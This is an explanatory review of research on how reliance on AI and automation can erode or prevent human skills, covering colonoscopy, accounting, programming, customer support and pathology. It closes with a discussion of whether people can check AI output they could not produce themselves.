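The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. The suspension freed time that the centres had spent on screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

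The five female doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall in detections, although they did only about a quarter of the colonoscopies. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4. The rate fell from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent at one centre but only from 21.7 to 20.9 at another.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may have contributed to the fall in detection. A centre whose detection rate is unusually high partly by luck will tend to have a lower rate next time, with or without AI. When the centre with the highest rate is excluded, detection still fell from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. Excluding that centre somewhat biases the test against finding a decline, because it also had the biggest fall. The rate fell at all four centres, and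 only four of the doctors improved.

Critics also point out that other measures did not get significantly worse, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but these results do not rule one out. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20 per cent, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. This drop was not statistically significant because the number varies so much from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the true number could have changed by nearly half in either direction.

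### Lost skill or lost effort?

Johan Hulleman, who studies people's reliance on AI at Manchester University, doubts that the doctors lost their skill. In Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), he said three months seemed a very short time to lose a skill that had taken 26 years to build. The researchers counted colonoscopies throughout those three months, so most took place even sooner after the AI arrived. Hulleman also thought differences between the patients might explain the fall, and pointed out that nobody knows how many growths there were to find.

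Three months is a short time to lose a skill, but a bad habit can easily form in that time. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told the same reporter that "we are subconsciously waiting for the green box to come out". The paper also suggests that doctors became less motivated and less focused. A doctor who can still find adenomas but searches less carefully has not been deskilled in the strict sense. Missing an adenoma this way is just as bad for the patient, but a reminder might solve the problem, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need practice.

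Two experiments make the habit plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. In the other, which Hulleman helped to lead, non-experts did worse at reading mammograms when they knew they could press a button for AI help. But AI help was available during both experiments. No green box would appear on the Polish doctors' days without AI, so the habit would have had to carry over from the days with it.

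The detection rate with AI on is also evidence against the idea that the doctors simply made less effort on days without it. If that were the whole explanation, they should have found adenomas in at least 28.4 per cent of patients with AI on, the rate in the earlier period. They found them in 25.3 per cent, although the adjusted comparison between the two is consistent with no real difference. Whatever lowered detection probably affected days both with and without AI. Possible causes are patients with fewer adenomas, a general habit of searching less carefully, or a real loss of skill.

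The researchers did not record how long each doctor spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Zhou considers this an important gap, because the time spent looking can strongly affect how much a doctor finds. If the doctors had become quicker, that would have suggested they were making less effort, though it would not have ruled out lost skill.

In one of several letters the journal published about the study in December 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors might be reallocating their skills. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. In this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing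 or wrong. The Polish study can't test this idea because it didn't measure most of what might have improved.

In another letter, the Israeli doctors Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised the problem of sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but were not counted in the study's detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori agreed in their reply that deskilling might be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and said trials were still needed to establish whether the effect was real.

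If the decline is real, earlier trials might also have exaggerated the benefits of AI. A trial run in Poland during the second period, after the doctors had AI, would have found that AI raised the detection rate from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, a gain of about three percentage points. But 25.3 per cent is about three points below the doctors' rate before they had AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had already been using it. Chance alone would also produce a gain the size of Poland's about one time in five.

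### A study that could tell the difference

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in a random order. But if AI weakens skills, the effect will carry over into the next period, making it hard to compare the periods with and without AI. A simpler design would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to continue without it. Changes in patients, seasons or workload would then affect both groups.

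Afterwards, all the doctors would work without AI. A second doctor could re-examine some of the same patients to find out what the first had missed, or the doctors could all search recorded videos in which experts had already identified the growths. The researchers would also need to record how long the doctors looked and where.

Researchers could then ask a random half of the doctors to search especially carefully, to separate skill from effort. If the doctors who had used AI caught up at once, the problem was probably effort, but if they needed weeks of practice, it was more likely to be skill. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, the study would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group, and more in practice, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

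### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

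| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, their detection rate was 36.3 per cent, which was hardly better than their initial rate once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. Some of these doctors did few colonoscopies in the last stage. Neither group showed a significant loss of skill or a lasting gain. Three of the experienced doctors did better than at the start, and three did worse.

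The result is reassuring but does not rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The measure also counts only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so it would not show whether doctors missed more of the smaller ones after using AI.

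The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI completely, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of performance may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Such a recovery would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill, but the two studies would also have these results if the Polish doctors' drop in performance was unrelated to AI.

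At one hospital in Yokohama, Japan, doctors switched between rooms with and without AI for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, compared 2,356 colonoscopies done there with AI and 2,356 done without it, matching the patients on their recorded characteristics. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the hospital introduced AI kept improving even when they worked without it, while those who had started with lower rates showed no significant change.

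This study is the best evidence against a steady decline, because the doctors used AI for so long. It can't show that AI made the stronger doctors better, since they might have improved anyway over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* still called it the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill doctors, though it noted that the study covered one hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The editorial also wrongly described the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors were highly experienced.

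Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. They noted that doctors found more cancers when working without AI, and suggested that the system might distract them with trivial growths. If so, doctors could be worse at finding serious disease when using AI, even if their adenoma detection rate rose.

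There were 31 cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. *Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's team, argues that the difference more likely came from the patients, because the cancers averaged about 21 millimetres across and doctors would be unlikely to need AI to see them.

The evidence on high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, is weaker still. The reply gives rates of 4.6 per cent without AI and 3.0 per cent with it, but the counts were 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages are probably shares of all the growths found, so finding more small growths with AI would lower the share even if doctors found just as many dangerous ones.

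A drop in later cancers would matter more to patients than any detection rate. In a large American study presented at a conference, 0.11 per cent of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 per cent before it, HMP Global Learning Network reported. The researchers compared two periods, so other improvements in care may explain part of the drop. Patients can still benefit from AI even if their doctors would do worse without it, just as automation can make flying safer while pilots get less practice.

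### Radiology and pathology

Most studies of radiologists have examined other questions. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight trainees score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request, and with AI built into their usual software. Comparing these conditions shows how much the tool helps, but not whether months of using it change what a radiologist can do alone.

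Some results for teaching are encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), junior radiologists learned to recognise cleft lip and palate on ultrasound scans of unborn babies. In repeated tests, one group that had trained with AI detected 86 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 77 to 83 per cent for a similar group that had trained without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality, though the study included only six doctors. Neither result shows what happens when an expert starts to rely on AI.

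In pathology, no published study seems to have tested the same specialists without AI before and after they used it in their daily work. The Mayo Clinic laboratory, for example, did not test its technologists this way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI, the Polish one, although the Japanese and Norwegian studies had already appeared.

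### What do health workers think?

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reported that 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. The figures come from the *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference tools and so has a commercial interest in how much doctors trust other companies' AI.

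The polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels between 11 and 14 March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Five trends expected to have an impact on healthcare* (2026). With samples this small, the true figures could easily be six or seven points higher or lower, and the difference between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

The survey question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which is broader than asking people whether they fear losing their own skills. Patients, who have no clinical skills to lose, also answered it, and 68 per cent of them were concerned. The survey also dealt mainly with generative AI, which doctors said they used most often to summarise medical literature or analyse data. Those tasks differ from marking a growth in the bowel with a green box.

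Other surveys found very different levels of concern. The American Medical Association found that 88 per cent of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, with stronger concern among those early in their careers. In another survey of clinicians, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, only 39 per cent expressed concern about relying too much on AI and losing skills as a result. Part of the gap must come from how the surveys counted concern, since the 88 per cent includes physicians who were only mildly concerned.

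None of these surveys tested anyone's performance. Doctors who worry about losing skill may not have lost any, and those who have may not notice. The Wolters Kluwer survey also took place seven months after news of the Polish study spread widely, so some respondents may have been concerned simply because they had read about it.

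## How can an organisation run out of people who know the work?

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff forgets anything. Suppose three people in a laboratory can isolate tumour cells by hand, and a machine takes over the work. One of them retires, and the laboratory sees no reason to hire a replacement. It closes its training post because too little manual work is left for a trainee to learn from. The written procedure goes out of date, and it never included everything the three knew from experience. When the last of them leaves, nobody at the laboratory can do the work by hand, although all three were still good at it when they left.

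Tests of pilots and doctors measure only the people who are still there, so they can't detect this kind of loss. *Deskilling dilemma*, a paper on medical education, mentions it as a possible harm of AI in hospitals, which could lose "collective expertise, teamwork, and training capacity".

### The accountants who lost their software

A Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees kept the accounts of many other businesses. It discovered how much its accountants depended on a program only after switching it off. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described what happened, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added later interviews.

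The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. A business spreads the cost of an asset over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and in the first year the company deducts €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 for tax. Its accountants must record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If they don't, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. Official guidance gives little practical help, so accountants learn this work mostly by doing it.

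With the program, they only had to enter an asset's price and choose a method of depreciation. It calculated both sets of figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax form. It also prepared answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask, and its maker updated it when the law changed. The company used it for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for about seven years (2008 to 2015) according to the fuller 2023 account.

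The managers removed the program in 2015, although it worked well, because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. They did not realise how much the program did or how heavily the accountants relied on it. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel.

Before the change, the company added only some of the features the accountants had requested for the new system. The accountants could not list everything they needed, because they no longer knew everything the old program did. One recalled that the company had left out a so-called "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures.

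Nobody made these allocations by hand, because the accountants did not know anyone had to. Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The 2018 paper reports that two years of allocations were missing. The accountants also found several times that they did not know how to calculate or report an asset's depreciation.

One accountant had forgotten how to do this work by hand, which is deskilling, and another on the same small team had never done it without the program, which is never-skilling. Bainbridge had worried in 1983 that later generations would lack the first generation's manual experience.

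### Why nobody noticed

The program was so reliable that the accountants had no reason to question it. The tax office asked fewer questions than before, and when it did ask, one accountant pasted in the program's prepared answer. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but sent them without checking them properly. They rarely used a feature that explained the program's calculations. One accountant often stopped listening during training on changes in the law, since the program would take care of them.

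The head of the unit knew the work well and was surprised to learn that her staff did not. When she asked one of them where some figures in a tax report had come from, the employee said they came from the program's report.

The company's one precaution had been to appoint an accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others what had changed. It only encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training, and nobody tested what they knew. The key user disliked the decision to remove the program and left soon afterwards. The resignation did serious damage because most of the other accountants had lost their knowledge by then.

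Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the decline to two vicious circles. In one, accountants who rely on the program pay less attention to the calculations and lose skill, which makes the manual work harder and the program more attractive. In the other, the company gets more work done and sees no errors, so its managers do not insist on training, and the accountants pay even less attention.

This explanation fits the interviews, but the evidence is limited. Only four of the 16 people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before or during the years they used the program. Some of the disruption would have happened anyway, because even accountants who had kept in practice would have needed more time to do the work in Excel. The missing allocations are stronger evidence of lost knowledge, because the accountants did not know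 that this part of the job existed.

### How the company recovered

The company first hired consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. The accountants studied the tax rules and the program's manual. They could still open old client records in the program, so they compared these with their new calculations to work out how the program had calculated its figures. They solved difficult cases together and wrote instructions for future staff. The managers arranged workshops and outside courses, and this time made attendance compulsory.

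By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One accountant, who had mainly done basic accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change. Her manager was frustrated that the company had removed the program without an equivalent replacement, but he was glad that the staff understood the work again. He still favoured more automation because profit margins were so thin. The company later tried to automate some of the repetitive work in the new system.

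The company could recover because other people still knew the work. The program's maker had experts, the local chamber of commerce ran courses, and anyone could read the tax rules. The company also had time to correct its mistakes before it faced penalties. A laboratory that had lost a rare manual technique might find no courses or consultants, and it could not recover tumour cells it had thrown away.

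### What people learn when AI does the work

The accountant who had never worked without the program had never learned how to. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this problem in a randomised trial at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week.

The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a software library that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program run several tasks at once, for example by continuing with one while waiting for another. Half the participants could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

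Anthropic reports that those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1 per cent of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

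The widest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing faults in code. Participants without AI had more practice at this, because they typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. They also met more errors that required understanding how Trio worked. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. If later studies find the same, programmers who learn with AI may fall furthest behind in the skill they most need for checking its code.

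The trial measured learning rather than the loss of an existing skill, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. The Polish doctors, by contrast, had been finding growths for decades before they had AI. The trial also doesn't show that the participants would never learn Trio, since they spent less than an hour on it and could have studied it later. It shows how never-skilling could begin, if people keep finishing tasks with AI and never go back to learn what they missed.

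It also suggests that never-skilling can affect experienced people. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar point about doctors, who may have long general experience but know little about a particular condition.

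Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted most of them into six groups:

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
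| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked about concepts or for explanations did about as well as the average participant without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning or already better at programming.

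Conditions in a real job could make the effect larger or smaller. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn Trio thoroughly. An employee who expected to use it for years might take more care to learn it. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents that do more of the work themselves, but they did not test this.

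Employers may also find it hard to get people to practise without AI. In two early pilots on a different recruitment platform, a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite a strict warning in the second pilot.

### Workers who kept what they learned

Some people do seem to learn from AI at work. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) discusses a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With the assistant, agents resolved on average 15 per cent more problems an hour, and new and less skilled agents gained the most.

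The assistant occasionally stopped working, which let the researchers see how agents managed without it. During these outages, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they had it. After three months they were faster, which suggests they had learned something. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many of its suggestions from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. According to *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, this evidence suggests that the system did not deskill the workforce.

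The evidence is encouraging but imprecise. The failures were rare and may have happened at unusual times. The researchers could measure how long the chats took during a failure, but not whether the agents solved the customers' problems. The study also covered only one kind of work at one firm.

Tsipursky contrasts it with an experiment on nearly 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. Students who could get answers from an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without AI. A second group used an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problems. They scored 127 per cent higher on the practice problems than the students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

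Tsipursky suggests that the support agents learned because they saw how customers responded to each reply and could use that in the next chat, while a student who copies an answer skips the practice. This is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. The tasks also differed, since a support agent can reuse a well-phrased question with another customer, but a student can't reuse the answer to one equation to solve the next.

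The assistant learned from conversations handled by the support company's best agents, so it could suggest their methods to beginners. If the best agents also start accepting its suggestions instead of writing their own replies, later versions will have fewer new methods to learn from. The researchers raised this possibility but found no sign that the assistant got worse during the study.

It is unclear whether AI is weakening or improving learning across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that records of AI use show what people produce with it, but not whether they could do the work alone. The paper proposes linking these records, with users' consent, to separate tests of ability, and varying whether the AI gives people answers, hints or feedback. Employers have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a team's output can rise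 while fewer of its members learn the work.

### How quickly a group of experts shrinks

A small model with invented numbers shows how departures and lack of practice combine. Twenty people can do a task by hand. Each year 8 per cent of them leave, and the organisation trains nobody. The average number left after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = 20 × 0.92ᵗ

This gives an average of about 13 people remaining after five years, nine after ten and four after twenty. If people leave independently of one another, anywhere from five to 13 remaining after ten years would be unsurprising.

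Suppose a machine does most of the work and leaves 60 cases a year to do by hand, and a person needs 12 cases a year to stay competent. If twenty people share the cases equally, each gets three, and none stays competent. Sixty cases are enough to keep only five people in practice (60 ÷ 12), however many the organisation employs.

The organisation could instead give all the cases to five people. They would stay competent, while the other fifteen got out of practice. When one of the five left, one of the fifteen could retrain and take over their cases. The organisation could keep five people competent this way for about sixteen years, until fewer than five of the original twenty remained. A manager who counted only the competent people would see no change, while the reserve fell from fifteen to zero.

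Training one new person each year slows the decline. The average number of people then follows

*N*(*t* + 1) = 0.92 × *N*(*t*) + 1

After ten years there are about 16 people instead of nine. The number eventually settles at 12.5, because 8 per cent of 12.5 is one, the same as the number who join each year. Keeping all 20 would take 1.6 trainees a year.

But adding trainees does not add cases, so it can leave everyone with less practice. If everyone shares the work equally, 16 people get about four cases each after ten years, while nine people would have had about seven each.

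| Policy | People after 10 years | With enough practice | People after 20 years | With enough practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no trainees | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Five people get the cases, no trainees | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal shares, one trainee a year | 16 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Five people get the cases, one trainee a year | 16 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If staff share the cases equally and no one new is trained, each person gets enough cases only once the others have left and four remain. By then, those four have gone more than sixteen years without enough practice, and they may have to relearn the work before they can do it safely.

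An organisation that needed only five competent people could manage with far fewer trainees. With 8 per cent leaving each year, it would lose an average of 0.4 people a year, so one new person every two and a half years would be enough. However, the trainee also needs cases to learn from, and if that means 12 in the first year, one of the five experienced people has to go without cases.

Real skill declines gradually, so someone who does 11 cases instead of 12 does not suddenly lose it. The long-haul pilots who landed less often, for example, were less precise but usually stayed within the limits. Real departures are also less regular than in the model, because colleagues of similar age tend to retire together.

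When fewer people get to practise the work, each departure does more harm. The model also assumes that people leave at the same rate whatever happens to the machine. But at the accounting company, the decision to remove the program upset the key user, so the company lost the program and its main expert at nearly the same time.

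## Can people oversee work that they cannot do themselves?

People can oversee work that they cannot do themselves if they can check the result without the missing skill. For example, a technician can test a cell sorter with a known number of tumour cells. But if the only test of a result is whether it looks right to an expert, someone needs to have that expertise. In experiments, even experts have sometimes abandoned a correct answer because a machine suggested a wrong one.

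### Is checking easier than doing?

One view is that judging a result takes the same knowledge as producing it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a paper on pathology, calls human expertise in the field "a prerequisite for meaningful oversight". A pathologist who looks at a slide has some idea of what the answer should be and notices when the AI's answer differs. Someone without one has nothing to compare the AI's answer with, like the Finnish accountants who did not notice the missing entries.

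Ong and colleagues similarly claim that pilots who have lost their skills are often slower to notice that something is wrong and less prepared to take over, but they give no measurements.

On the other hand, many results are much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. An airline passenger who cannot fly a plane can still recognize a bad landing. Bainbridge's "impossible task" was checking a computer's decisions in real time, not testing its results afterwards.

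Each view is right about some tasks, depending on whether the checker has evidence about the result that does not come from the skill itself, and how much work it takes to use that evidence. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases. People also need to be willing to check. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

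### What a checker has to go on

| Evidence | Example | What the checker needs | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible outcome | A passenger feels a hard landing | Ordinary experience | Near misses, and harm that appears much later |
| A test sample with known content | A laboratory adds 100 tumour cells to healthy blood and counts how many come out | A correct sample and a written procedure | Errors that only other kinds of sample would reveal |
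| A formal proof checker | A computer verifies every step of a proof | Enough mathematics to understand the theorem | A theorem that does not mean what people think |
| An expert's judgement | A pathologist estimates the share of tumour cells on a slide | The skill itself | Anything the expert overlooks |

A passenger can judge a landing only after it happens, which is too late to prevent a bad one, and has little idea of how close the flight came to an accident. An aircraft can approach much too fast, touch down gently, and stop with hardly any runway left. Outcomes are most useful for oversight when they appear quickly and bad ones do little harm, because people can then correct the machine as they go. In medicine, outcomes can take years to appear. If a doctor and an AI system both miss a growth in the bowel, the patient may find out only when it has become cancer.

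People without the skill can also check whether a machine is working within its limits, as pilots do when they compare the crosswind with the maximum allowed for autoland. As Ong and colleagues point out, language models have no comparable alerts. They can give a wrong answer that sounds completely confident.

Experts can sometimes turn a matter of judgement into something others can check. Pathologists normally estimate the share of tumour cells by eye, because counting every cell takes too long. But if experts mark every cell in a few hundred images once, anyone can compare a program's estimates with the resulting counts. The marked images record some of the experts' knowledge, although somebody will have to update them if the laboratory changes its dyes or starts to see different tumours.

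### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest case of people overseeing work they cannot do themselves. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if one does not. Someone who could not have found the proof, and cannot follow it, can run the check and learn whether the proof is valid, regardless of who or what wrote it or how convincing it looks.

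The overseer has to trust the kernel, but that is a single, fairly short program that many people can examine. Somebody also has to read the theorem carefully. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because those include no negative numbers. A reader who does not know this may misunderstand a theorem that involves subtraction. A theorem can also be true but empty. Any statement about all even primes greater than 2 is true, because there are none. Spotting such problems takes some mathematical knowledge, though usually far less than finding the proof.

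People who use AI to produce a correct proof may still be unable to explain it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, have changed their rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee expects that people who write such papers could not answer questions about their results or suggest what to try next. A proof checker confirms only that a theorem is true, so people still have to judge whether it matters and whether the methods used to prove it could be useful elsewhere.

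Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. An author must also present each paper in a video of about 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

The committee calls these rules experiments. STOC's public list of submissions contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If the 99 committee members did all the reading and each paper needed three readers, each member would read about 50. As the number of proofs grows, computers can check more of them, but the number of experts who can judge their importance does not grow with it.

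### Pathologists with an AI adviser

Most work has no proof checker, so oversight often depends on people reviewing the machine's output. These reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images online, then did so again after a two-week break with an AI program's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The estimates came from a real program that the researchers had trained on one set of breast cancer images and then used on others as well. It was highly accurate on about half the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

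On average, the AI made the participants' estimates more accurate. Without a time limit, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 when they used the AI. With ten seconds per image, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI, the participant crossed that threshold to agree with the program. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, but 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The changes therefore added nine errors overall at a threshold where an error could affect a patient's treatment, even though the average estimate improved.

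The 38 wrong switches are 7 per cent of the 560 estimates made with AI. The chance that an expert who starts with the right answer will follow wrong advice must be higher, because in many cases the program was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But the program may not have caused all of the switches. A pathologist who says 24 per cent one day might say 27 per cent two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot show how often this happened.

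Participants made 19 wrong switches with the time limit and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases, chance could easily produce that gap. The evidence that hurried participants relied more on the program is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference that chance would produce about 2 per cent of the time.

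An expert does not have to trust the program completely to end up with a wrong answer. Write *I* for the expert's initial estimate, *A* for the AI's estimate and *w* for the weight the expert gives to the AI. The final estimate is then

*F* = (1 − *w*) × *I* + *w* × *A*

Suppose the expert's first estimate is 20 per cent, which is correct, and the program's is 40. If the expert gives the program's estimate a weight of 0.44, close to what Rosbach and colleagues found, the final estimate is 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or 28.8 per cent. The expert has given more weight to their own view, but the final estimate is on the wrong side of 25 per cent. Averaging is often sensible because two independent estimates tend to be more accurate together than either alone, but it does harm when the expert was right and the program was badly wrong.

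More experienced participants relied less on the program. Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. An earlier account of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), notes that participants had no background information about the patients and might have been less careful than at work.

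### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

All of Rosbach and colleagues' participants worked in the field. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a mole. They judged every photograph both with and without AI, which was right about ten of the 12. Overall, AI raised their accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

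| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Answer and a heat map of the photograph | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Answer and similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Answer and a written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, which suggests that many participants followed the AI rather than checking it. They still did better overall because the AI was wrong only one time in six. If the effects in the last row stayed the same, people would do worse with the AI than without it once it was wrong more than 39 per cent of the time (13.4 ÷ 34.5). People who cannot do a task can therefore benefit from an AI that is usually right without really overseeing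 it.

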